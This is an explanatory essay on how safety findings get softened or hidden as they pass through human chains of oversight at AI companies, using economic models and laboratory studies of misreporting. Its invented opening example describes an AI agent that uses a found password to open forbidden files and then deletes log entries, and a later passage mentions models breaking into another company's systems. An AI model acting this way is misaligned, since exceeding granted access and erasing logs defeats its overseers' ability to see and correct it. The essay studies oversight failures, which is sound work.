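# Misreporting by Frightened Intermediaries in Human Chains of AI Oversight

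## How safety reports travel upward at an AI company

AI companies test their models before and after release, but the people who run the tests rarely decide what to do about the results. Findings pass through a *chain of oversight*, the sequence of people between those who observe a system and someone with the authority to act. The people in the middle are *intermediaries*, such as team leads, auditors and local officials, who receive information from below and pass a version of it upward. Sometimes they falsify or soften it because telling the truth would harm their own interests. Economists, psychologists and official inquiries have studied this problem in hospitals, government departments and other workplaces, and AI companies are a newer setting for it.

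In an invented example, a tester is checking an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, a week before launch. In 6 of 200 trial runs, the agent opens files it has no permission to open, using a password it found in an old script. In two of those runs, it then deletes the log entry. The tester reports all of this to her team lead. He tells the company's safety group that the agent "occasionally exceeds permissions in unusual setups, fix under way". The safety group writes "known permissions issue, fix identified" in its summary. The executive who approves the launch sees a slide with a green mark and the words "minor issues, mitigated".

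The report lost its numbers and its mention of the deleted logs at the first hand-off. The fix, first described as under way, was later reported as finished, although nobody had finished it. The executive could not tell from the slide why it was so mild. The team lead may have been afraid of being the man who delayed the launch, or he may have had forty reports to condense that afternoon, and these problems need quite different remedies.

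### The chain at OpenAI

In a *safety review*, an AI company tests a model, judges its risks and decides whether to train, use or release it. OpenAI describes its review in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and, from May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Who first sees a problem depends on the model's stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, a tester or the engineer on call to answer alerts will probably see the problem first. After release, it may be one of the platform safety teams, which watch how people use the models and, according to OpenAI (2025), pass what they learn back to the teams that work on models earlier. Automated monitors, customers, regulators and journalists also find problems. Whoever finds one then has to *escalate* it, which means passing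 it to someone with more authority to act.

Before release, staff run automated tests with warning levels fixed in advance. The results then go into a Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how a reader interprets them. A Safeguards Report sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. Both are *status reports*, a term that covers any account of how work or a system stands, from a single test result to a green mark on a dashboard. OpenAI does not say in the framework who writes either report. Somebody has to decide which observations are noteworthy, and an intermediary who wanted to play down a finding could easily do so at this step.

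Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI calls this role Leadership. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair. It can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

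The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees Leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Under the framework, however, the committee gets those reports from Leadership, so the executives it oversees are also intermediaries, and a chief executive can soften a report just as a team lead can.

Two provisions let information skip some of these steps. Any employee can raise a concern under a separate policy or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The summary seems more useful against the kind of shrinkage in the example, because the tester could compare it with what she found if she thought to ask for it.

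Her finding might never enter this route. The Preparedness Framework covers harm involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. An agent that opens the wrong files would more likely fall under OpenAI's incident response plan. OpenAI says that under this plan, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. An intermediary can lose the finding at any of these decisions, even if no one changes what it says.

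OpenAI changed parts of the chain during 2026. In August the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Someone would then have to write a status report much earlier in a model's life.

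The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies it. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these risk leads report to its head of safety. The case for the arrangement, according to TNW, is that warnings filed with a central team can be forgotten, while analysts who work beside the engineers see more. The case against is that the judgement now rests with people inside the teams that ship the product. The change may remove a hand-off from the reporting chain, but it also exposes the intermediary more directly to launch deadlines.

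### Outside the company

OpenAI's 2025 framework promises independent testing only where the company judges that a release warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* went further, announcing that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, which could let an assessor hear about a test directly from the tester instead of depending on the slide.

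Regulators are further up the chain. OpenAI investigates an incident, determines whether the law requires a report, and then sends the authorities what they require. In the European Union, the board of its Irish subsidiary also oversees the most serious risks. A regulator who relies on the company's notice therefore receives information that has passed through every earlier hand-off. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, seems to want outsiders to rely on firmer evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

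Other companies' chains are often harder to draw. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements that companies' policies share, but the policies give few details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies, including OpenAI, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and it was generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than its documents describe.

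A second chain runs through any company that uses someone else's model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term *deployers* for organisations that serve models, or applications built on them, to end users. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' notes, and a nurse notices that it leaves out allergies. She tells the head of her ward, who may tell a committee. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the Harvard physician David Bates described committees that review AI in medicine and praised the health system Kaiser Permanente for introducing a chief AI officer. He also said that efforts to reduce risk in medicine often depend on spontaneous reporting, and achieve less than people had hoped.

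If the hospital passes on the nurse's finding, it goes to the vendor, which may forward it to the developer as a support ticket. The finding then starts again at the bottom of the developer's reporting chain. By then it has passed through two organisations, each with its own reasons to play it down, and losses compound with each hand-off.

### Misreporting and punitive targets

*Misreporting* means falsifying, softening, delaying or omitting information that the reporter knows the recipient would want. Falsifying means stating something one believes is untrue, such as writing "mitigated" when one knows the fix does not exist yet. Softening means choosing words that are literally defensible but will leave the reader less worried than the facts warrant, such as "occasionally exceeds permissions." A team lead who holds the finding until the Monday after launch has delayed it, even if he then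 sends every detail. Leaving out the deleted logs in the example is an omission if the team lead knew the executive would care about them.

That proviso matters because every intermediary has to shorten things, and an executive who received all 200 transcripts would be no better informed. An intermediary who leaves out only what they sincerely believe is trivial is summarising rather than misreporting.

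A *punitive target* is a required result that someone is penalized for missing, for example by dismissal, lost promotion or public blame. A standard can be demanding without being punitive. OpenAI's rule that a model above a certain danger threshold must have strong safeguards before release delays the product, but it becomes a punitive target for a team lead only if his own prospects depend on the launch date. The penalty also has to depend on the *reported* result, because otherwise he could not avoid it by changing the report instead of the model.

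Rewards can have much the same effect, because people who count on a bonus feel its loss as a penalty. At the same workshop, the psychologist Cristina Banks observed that rewarding workers for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

People can also be afraid when they have no target to meet. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studies *psychological safety*, the shared belief in a group that admitting errors or raising concerns will not bring punishment. In work for the National Academies, she listed oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of looking negative among the reasons staff keep quiet. None of these requires a quota or a deadline. Evidence that frightened people stay silent therefore does not by itself show that punitive targets silence them, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it did.

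### Fear and its rivals

If fear of a penalty shapes what people report, they should omit bad news more than good news. They should omit more when the penalty is larger and less when it is removed, and they should say things in private that they leave out of their reports. At least five other causes can also make reports milder as they move up the company.

| Explanation | The team lead in the example | What would tell it from fear |
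|---|---|---|
| Ambition | He wants credit for a smooth launch. | He goes on shading reports after the penalty has gone, as long as the prize remains. |
| Overload | He has forty reports to condense by five o'clock. | Good news goes missing as often as bad, losses rise with the workload, and he tells the whole story when someone asks. |
| Unclear thresholds | He does not know whether 6 runs in 200 call for escalation. | Colleagues with nothing at stake disagree about the same case, and a written rule cures the loss while the penalties stay. |
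| Honest misjudgement | He thinks the problem is trivial. | His private notes and messages match what he sent upward. |
| An overruled report | He passed on everything. | The full finding reached the executive before the decision. |

Unclear thresholds deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because an engineer with no rule about what to escalate can fail to escalate a problem without feeling at fault. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define unacceptable risk with words such as "severe", without measurable conditions. OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers for escalation after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

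When an executive overrules a safety report, no information has been lost, so calling the failure misreporting would blame the person who made the report for the executive's decision. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, so someone with access to those records could check whether a warning arrived, but outsiders mostly have to guess.

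None of these tests is conclusive. A frightened person may convince himself that the problem is small, and then his private notes will match his report. He can also blame overload, because "I didn't get to it" is hard to disprove. And staff whose warnings executives keep overruling may stop sending them because it seems pointless, which looks just like fear to the executives.

### Why the kinds of evidence need separate weighing

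Most of the evidence on frightened intermediaries comes from outside AI, and some of it applies to AI companies better than the rest. A grain official and a team lead at an AI company both send figures to a superior who cannot easily see the facts. But an AI company can often rerun a test, while a harvest cannot be repeated. This should make a *back-check*, an independent repeat of a measurement to see whether the first report was true, easier at an AI company than in many of the places where researchers have documented false reporting.

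Each method also misses something different. An economic model can show that a penalty would give a rational person reason to hide bad news, but not how often real people do. Laboratory experimenters can isolate a penalty's effect by assigning it at random, though their volunteers don't risk losing a career. Official statistics may show suspiciously many results just on the safe side of a target, but not what the officials were thinking. Interviews reveal more about motive, but the people willing to talk are probably not the most frightened. Inquiries can obtain internal documents, but governments usually set them up after something has gone badly wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. Records from AI companies bear most directly on the question, but there are few of them, and they tend to be written by the company itself or by people in a dispute with it.

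Successful concealment leaves few records, so the known cases are mostly ones in which concealment failed. These may involve clumsier people or bigger disasters than those that stayed hidden. A company whose files contain no complaints could therefore have honest staff with little to report or frightened staff who are good at hiding things, and no one could tell which from the files alone.

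## Economic models of why bad news is hidden

Economists usually treat concealment as a calculation. This leaves out most of what it is like to be afraid, but it shows which changes would alter the decision. Take the team lead from the invented example, a week before launch. If he admits the problem, he pays a cost *A*, perhaps a bad review or a lost promotion. If he hides it, he pays a larger cost *H*, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Hiding therefore costs him *qH* on average, and if he cares only about himself he hides the problem when

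*A* > *qH*

The numbers below are made up, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | *A* | *H* | *q* | *qH* | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | Hides |
| Both penalties double | 20 | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | Hides |
| Discovery becomes likelier | 10 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | Reports |
| Admitting costs less | 5 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | Reports |
| Only the penalty for hiding doubles | 10 | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | Reports |

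An executive who announces that she will double the penalty for every failure, reported or not, gets no more reports than before, because both sides of the inequality double. The outcome depends on whether *q* exceeds *A*/*H*, a ratio that is one third at the starting point.

Doubling *H* alone works in theory. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose unfavourable information, and concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to make them disclose more. Inside a company, though, *H* is limited, because an employer can't do much more than dismiss someone. If the team lead would already lose his job for admitting a missed target, *A* is about as large as *H*, and he is better off hiding the problem unless discovery is nearly certain. This is a good reason to think that punitive targets are particularly harmful, because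 they use up the penalty that the company could have reserved for concealment.

The inequality cannot separate fear from ambition, since both count towards *A* and either may lead an official to hide the same report. The economist Anthony Downs separated them in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), calling officials who pursue power, income and prestige "climbers" and those who want to keep what they have "conservers".

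### Losses across several layers

The team lead controls only one hand-off. Suppose that four intermediaries each pass on bad news with probability 0.8, independently. Only about 41% of it (0.8⁴) reaches the top, even though each intermediary passes on most of what they hear. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts how Oliver Williamson, an economist of organisations, used this kind of multiplication in 1967 to argue that loss of control limits the size of firms.

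Downs and fellow economist Gordon Tullock considered taller hierarchies. If each of six filterings removes half the information, only 1/64, or less than 2%, remains. Downs hypothesized that distortions often accumulate as the number of levels rises, though his short paper gives no data for this. He thought top officials could end up with an overly optimistic picture that reflected their own preconceptions.

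Some real chains have more than six layers. According to *People on People on People* (Light, 2017), nurses in American veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers in 2002, and air traffic controllers through twelve. If each layer passed on 80% of the bad news it received, about 13% of the nurses' bad news and 7% of the controllers' would reach the top. It is hard to believe that so little news of serious dangers gets through, so either 80% is too low for such news or people find ways around the chain.

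Much of this loss can occur without fear. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on *serial reproduction*, in which each person copies the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn a picture of an owl, it was recognisably a cat, and presumably none of them had anything to gain from the change. An Econlib essay on experts in large organisations adds that replacing jargon with plain language can lose precision. It also notes that a bigger organisation gathers more information, so its leaders may still know more than they would with fewer layers.

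The multiplication also assumes that the four intermediaries decide independently, but they may not if they all fear the same executive. Suppose they all pass on everything when he is receptive, which is 80% of the time, and hide everything when he is furious. Each intermediary still passes on 80% of the bad news on average, but now 80% of it arrives instead of 41%. Less information can therefore be lost overall when the intermediaries share a fear than when they lapse independently at the same average rate. But the losses come together, and probably on the subjects that make him furious.

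Shared fear also undermines redundant reporting channels. Downs thought organisations needed these, along with routes around the middle levels, so that the top could check for distortion. Two independent chains that each deliver 41% of bad news would together deliver about 65%, but if everyone in both chains withholds bad news at the same times, the second chain adds nothing. A harsher executive weakens every link at once. If the chance that each of four layers passes on bad news falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the share that reaches the top falls from 41% to 13%. The team lead may even feel safer hiding the problem, because the colleagues most likely to discover it have the same reason to hide it.

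### Paying people for early warnings

An employer who wants to hear bad news could try reducing the penalty for delivering it. Levitt and Snyder (1997) examined what this would involve in *Is no news bad news?*. In their model, an employer offers a worker a contract, and the worker then decides how hard to work, which the employer cannot see. The worker privately receives an early signal, *x*, the probability that the project will succeed, and reports a value for *x* that may be false. The employer then decides whether to cancel the project. If it continues, everyone learns how it turned out. Finally, the employer pays the worker.

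If the employer cannot cancel the project, she pays nothing extra for honest reports. Under the best contract, she pays the worker according to the final outcome, regardless of what he told her, so he has no reason to lie. She can even act on his warning, for example by licensing another company's technology as a backup, provided that the outcome of his project stays visible. Levitt and Snyder infer that there is "nothing intrinsic to bad news" that makes it hard to communicate.

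If she uses the warning to cancel the project and then pays the worker the same low wage as for a failure, he would do better to keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. She therefore has to pay him less than for a success but more than for a failure he did not warn her about.

Suppose she pays 10 for a success, 0 for a failure without warning, and 4 for a warning that leads her to cancel. A worker who sees a 30% chance of success expects 3 if he stays quiet, so he warns her and gets 4. At 45% he expects 4.5 from staying quiet, so he doesn't warn her. The team lead's inequality also describes his choice. Warning costs him 6, the difference between the pay for success and the pay for a warning. If he stays quiet, he risks losing 10, and the probability of discovery is the probability that the project fails.

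Rewarding a worker for reporting bad news weakens his incentive to work hard. A lazy worker is more likely to see a poor signal, and the payment of 4 makes up for some of what he loses. If the employer cancels the project, she also never learns whether it would have succeeded, which was her only evidence of how hard he had worked. To keep him working, she has to raise the pay for success, so early warning increases her wage bill. Levitt and Snyder say that milder interventions, such as adding resources or making a well-timed phone call, can also make the outcome weaker evidence of his effort.

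Levitt and Snyder prove that any contract that gets high effort at the lowest cost will let some loss-making projects continue. Suppose a success earns the company 30 and a failure loses it 30. Before wages, a project breaks even at a 50% chance of success, and one with a 45% chance loses 3 on average. An employer who was told "45%" would want to cancel. Under the wages above, she lets the project run because the worker warns her only when the chance is below 40%. Cancelling a project just below break-even saves almost nothing but still weakens the worker's incentive. She should, however, cancel at least some of the projects that are almost certain to fail.

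She also has to keep this promise when the bad news arrives, which may be difficult. If she cannot commit to it, she will cancel every project below break-even, and this may reduce the worker's effort so much that she does better never to ask for warnings. One solution is to pay the same three wages and let the worker decide whether to cancel. He then cancels exactly the projects that she would have promised to cancel. Levitt and Snyder also suggest that a boss can avoid meddling by being too busy to intervene.

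The case for letting a bad project run is much weaker in a safety review. The employer in the economic model bears the whole loss herself, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who never agreed to the bargain. The wage structure seems more useful. It still penalizes both warnings and silent failures, but it penalizes warnings less.

Levitt and Snyder also explain why outsiders can be useful. An independent auditor has no stake in how the project has gone so far, so he has no reason to hide bad news about it. But if he misses something, he then has a mistake of his own to hide. The outside organisations that now assess OpenAI's models from inside the company could face the same problem if they approve a model that later causes trouble.

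### How a quick response exposes the person who reported

Unlike the worker in Levitt and Snyder's model, who reports on his own project, the tester knows something that could embarrass someone who has power over her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied a game with three players. A monitor knows whether an agent is misbehaving. A principal can intervene against the agent but relies solely on the monitor's report, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. The journal version appeared in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*.

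Suppose the company's safety group inspects a team whenever its tester complains and never otherwise. Any inspection then reveals that the tester complained, so the team lead can threaten in advance to punish her if one happens. If the threat works, she doesn't complain, there is no inspection, and he never has to punish her. The safety group hears no complaints and may well conclude that the team has no problems.

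Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group inspects after 60% of the weeks with a complaint and 30% of the weeks without one. If the tester complains one week in ten, only about 18% of inspections follow a complaint. A team lead who punished her after every inspection would usually be punishing her for something she had not done. He would have to keep punishing her even if she stayed silent, which makes the threat harder to maintain and gives her less reason to obey.

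The safety group ignores 40% of complaints and inspects some teams that no one has complained about, but it may receive complaints that it would otherwise never have heard. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a successful policy has to *garble* the monitor's information in some way like this, so that the response does not reveal what the monitor reported.

The group cannot know in advance how much randomness it needs, because it does not know how frightened the tester is. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's rule of thumb is "first get monitors to complain, then scale up enforcement", without changing how much an intervention reveals. The safety group might start by inspecting after 10% of complaints and 5% of silences. Inspections would then be so rare that the team lead would have little to gain from threats. If complaints came in, the group could raise the rates to 60% and 30%, which keeps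 the ratio at two to one.

This works only if a random inspection looks like any other. If the inspector asks about deleted log entries, the team lead will know who talked, especially if only one person ran the test. A related method called hard garbling, which researchers later tried in Bangladesh, protects people by randomly recording some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded accusation doesn't prove that the person made it.

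Harsher punishment for the person accused can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim's willingness to report depends more on whether others will report too. Reports can then become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse stays common. Pei and Strulovici propose a smaller punishment as one remedy. A permissions bug is very different from abuse, so the result may not carry over to model testing, but it is a reason not to assume that harsher punishment always makes reports more truthful.

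### Yes men

People can also distort what they report when nobody has threatened them. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to put effort into finding something out but has no objective measure of how well he did, so a supervisor has to judge his answer against her own opinion. If the worker has some idea of that opinion, he does better by moving his answer towards it. Pay meant to reward effort then also rewards agreement. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

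An Econlib article that draws on Tullock makes a cruder version of this point about government offices. It argues that supervisors who have no clear measure of performance promote people for things like flattery, seniority and popularity.

Suppose the tester finds that the agent misbehaves in 3% of runs, and she knows the team lead expects 1%. A yes man might report "one or two per cent", and so might a frightened tester. But if the team lead were convinced that the agent was dangerous and expected 10%, a yes man would report more than 3%, while a frightened tester would still have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants to know whether a company has a problem with fear or with conformity could therefore look at what staff report to managers who expect bad results.

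Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms do not have to choose between effort and honesty, because an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both. The conflict is therefore not a mathematical necessity, though a company might still struggle to write such a contract for a safety tester.

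An adviser can even mislead a boss whose goals he almost entirely shares. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser wants what the boss wants, except that he ignores the value to her of choosing no project. He sometimes recommends the project that looks better over one that would be better for both of them. A product team that wants the best for its company but sees no value in not launching would fit this description, even if no one on it was afraid or dishonest in the usual sense.

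### Whether the assumptions hold

The team lead in the inequality knows *q*, but a real team lead would have to guess it. He may think detection is likely because he hears mostly about colleagues who were caught, or unlikely because he knows several who weren't. A back-check changes his behaviour only if he knows about it and believes in it. He might also avoid the decision by never running the test, so that he has nothing to hide.

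An intermediary may not think he is hiding anything. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled collective denial in organisations by assuming that people choose how to interpret and remember signals about the future. Someone who has persuaded himself that the problem is trivial will not respond to a penalty for concealment, because he does not think it applies to him.

The assumption of pure self-interest is too strong, and Downs did not make it. He supposed that officials follow their own interests "at least part of the time", and that some are also loyal to a policy, an organisation or the whole of society. Volunteers in laboratories often refuse to lie even when they would gain by lying. The model can easily include the team lead's aversion to dishonesty, *L*. He then hides the problem only if *A* > *qH* + *L*. At the starting point in the table, he reports it if *L* is above 4. Softening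 bad news probably troubles people less than outright lying, so *L* may be small for the kind of misreporting that matters most here.

The shakiest assumption in these models is that the superior wants the truth. Downs thought that top officials fear thorough investigations by outsiders and go to great lengths to avoid them. Levitt and Snyder suggest that a police chief may gain little from knowing what officers do on the street, which could explain why many police departments punish mistakes severely and hear little about them. An executive may prefer not to receive a written warning if it would force her to delay a launch. If so, it suits her that subordinates suffer for admitting problems, and she has no reason to change that. Someone above her, such as a board or a regulator, would then have to apply the models' remedies.

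### Which predictions can be checked

Levitt and Snyder concede that their model is too stylised, and systematic data too scarce, for a direct test. But an experimenter can test parts of the theory by setting *A*, *H* and *q* and seeing whether people respond as the inequality predicts. The most useful test may be to double both penalties, which should have no effect. If people then hid more bad news, fear would be affecting their choices in a way that the inequality doesn't include.

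*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a laboratory study published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, tested a related theory, in which people disclose even unfavourable information because others will assume the worst if they stay silent. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. They seem to have calculated how much to withhold, since the amount depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

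A company could measure how much information is lost at each layer by planting a known problem at the bottom of the chain and comparing what each layer writes about it. Losses should be scattered across the company if they are independent, but cluster under particular executives if they come from a shared fear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory also implies that complaints should rise when inspections become partly random, even if nobody's conduct has changed.

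It is much harder to recover the values of *A*, *H* and *q* that a team lead had in mind when he wrote his report. Anyone who can choose the numbers freely after the event can make the inequality fit any silence.

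## Laboratory experiments on withholding bad news

Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing whether people hide more bad news when the penalty for honesty is larger, because the experimenter sets the penalties. But in many of the experiments cited on this subject, participants had little or nothing to lose by being honest, and some of them still hid the truth.

### Reluctance without a penalty

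In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people are slower to pass on bad news than good. They called this the *MUM effect*, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted an experiment in which only the badness of the news could explain the hesitation. They therefore tried to exclude anything the recipient had previously done to the messenger, any working relationship between them, any link between the messenger and the news, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

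Rosen and Tesser removed the threat of punishment from their experiments on the MUM effect, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, so the effect is not evidence that employees fear punishment. Their result suggests that some bad news would go unreported in a company even if it never punished anyone.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a field experiment that put people even closer to the position of an intermediary. The researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card's message was either good or bad for the addressee, and either important or unimportant. People returned more of the good messages than the bad ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had not caused the news and did not know the addressee, so they can hardly have kept the cards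 for fear of blame. The result is discouraging because important messages are the ones a safety review most needs.

Reluctance may not fully explain why people share bad news less often than good news. Dibble and Levine (2010), in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, asked whether people are reluctant to share bad news, eager to share good news, or both. Whichever is true, a company where bad news gets lost more often than good news cannot conclude from this alone that its staff are afraid.

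Kindness may also lead people to withhold bad news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, set out to test whether people who keep bad news from a close friend are protecting the friend or themselves. A later experiment with 309 participants, *It’s More Than Self-Presentation*, varied whether the news was good or bad and whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email. If messengers worried mainly about how they came across, they might be less reluctant to share bad news in writing. Participants were more reluctant to share bad news than good news, and the channel made no difference. In contrast with earlier work, this result fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with appearances.

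A team lead probably worries less about an executive's feelings than about a friend's. But if he is withholding bad news to spare the executive's feelings, a promise not to punish him will not make him more candid.

### Goals and false scores

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested a target that people could miss with almost no penalty. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told 57 of the students to do their best. Another 44 had a goal of nine words a round, and the remaining 53 had the same goal and could keep $2 for every round in which they met it. Nine words was a hard goal, at the 90th percentile of an earlier group's performance.

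The students then checked their own work, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. They put their unnamed workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. They did not know that an extra round had given each of them a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet.

| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
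|---|---|---|---|
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |

Students with goals overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, and students without goals did not. Carelessness does not explain this pattern, because careless students would have understated their results about as often. The money may have made no difference, since the gap between the two goal groups was not statistically significant. The differences in output weren't significant either, so although the goals clearly led to false claims, they may not have led students to produce more words. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to raise output.

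Most of the lies were small. Students who lied about some misses and admitted others had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they admitted missing. Although everyone in the paid group could have taken unearned money anonymously, only one student took money for a round he or she admitted missing, and the amount was $1. Any others who took unearned money first ticked a box saying they had earned it.

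These students had little to fear, since missing a goal meant forgoing at most $2 and nobody could trace a false claim to a name. The experiment therefore shows that a target can lead people to make false reports even without a penalty for missing it, but not whether a penalty would lead to more of them. Schweitzer and colleagues thought that goals might do less harm where other people can see the work and hold someone to account. They advised managers to watch employees especially closely when they are near a goal or a deadline.

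### Admitting a mistake to someone who can punish it

In *The Honesty Penalty*, the Amsterdam economists Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) added punishment to the experiment. They predicted that managers would blame workers more for mistakes that cost more, and that workers would therefore hide the most expensive ones. If they were right, an organisation would be least likely to learn of the mistakes it most needed to correct.

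In the first study, which used a vignette, 243 people imagined managing a small factory with a mechanic who sometimes makes a servicing mistake. A day without problems earned the factory $600 in one version and $10,000 in the other. If the mechanic admitted a mistake, the factory still made $400, but if he hid it, the machine broke down and the factory made nothing. Participants rated how much they blamed him and set his bonus, knowing that the average bonus was $1,000.

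With the larger sum at stake, average blame for an admitted mistake rose, as predicted, from 4.6 to 5.2 on a nine-point scale, and the bonus fell by $200. The mechanic still did better by admitting the mistake, because participants gave him only about $400 after a breakdown he had not explained.

The first laboratory experiment put 264 participants in teams of one manager and two workers, with real money at stake. The workers did simple sums and named the colour of printed words that spelled out other colours. They made a mistake in about half the rounds, even though these tasks look easy. Each worker learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and those who had could admit it or keep quiet.

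The manager then chose between two projects. The ambitious one paid each member of the team €10 or €20, depending on the version of the experiment, but only €2 if either worker had made a mistake. It also failed by chance one time in five, so a failure did not prove that a worker had hidden a mistake. The safe project always paid €4 each. Finally, the manager could deduct up to €2 from the workers' pay, at no cost to herself.

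The second experiment had 144 new participants. Sloof and colleagues raised the limit on deductions to €12 and set the two prizes further apart, at €8 and €40. In the table, the extra deduction is how much more a worker lost by admitting a mistake than by hiding one.

| Prediction | Vignette study | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers punish an admitted mistake more when more is at stake | Held: bonus of $674 instead of $874 | Failed: extra deduction of €0.13 with the high prize, €0.22 with the low | Failed: €0.08 with the high prize, €0.27 with the low |
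| Workers hide more mistakes when more is at stake | – | Failed: 35% with the high prize, 33% with the low | Failed: 44% with the high prize, 42% with the low |
| Managers punish admissions less when teams stay together | – | Failed: €0.24 in both kinds of team | – |
| Workers hide fewer mistakes when teams stay together | – | Failed: 36% in stable teams, 32% in changing ones | – |

Workers still hid 34% of mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Hiding usually cost them money. In the first experiment, members of teams that hid a mistake earned an average of €2.17 each before deductions, compared with €3.88 when someone admitted it. The extra deduction for admitting a mistake averaged only €0.18 in the first experiment and €0.17 in the second, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hiding also became more common over time, rising from roughly 30% of mistakes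 in the first round to 45% in the tenth.

In the first experiment, managers deducted less from a team after an admission than after an unexplained failure, but a worker who was the only one to admit a mistake bore about 85% of the team's deduction. That worker lost €0.54 on average, while a worker who hid a mistake and let the other worker confess lost €0.09. In the invented example of the agent that opened forbidden files, the company would gain from an honest report, but the team lead who sent it might bear most of any penalty.

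Sloof and colleagues argue that this tempts workers to leave the confessing to their teammates. The workers' beliefs about each other don't fit that argument very well. In the second experiment, those who said they expected others to own up were *more* likely to own up themselves, though they may have stated that expectation to justify their own choices after the fact. The economists also suggest that workers wanted to look capable. That is a kind of fear, but a manager could not remove it by promising no deductions.

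Another result suggests that punishment is a weak explanation for hiding mistakes. In teams that stayed together, workers hid 33% of their mistakes when their manager never punished anyone and 36% when their manager punished admissions more than silence. The difference was not significant, but only four of these managers never punished anyone, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

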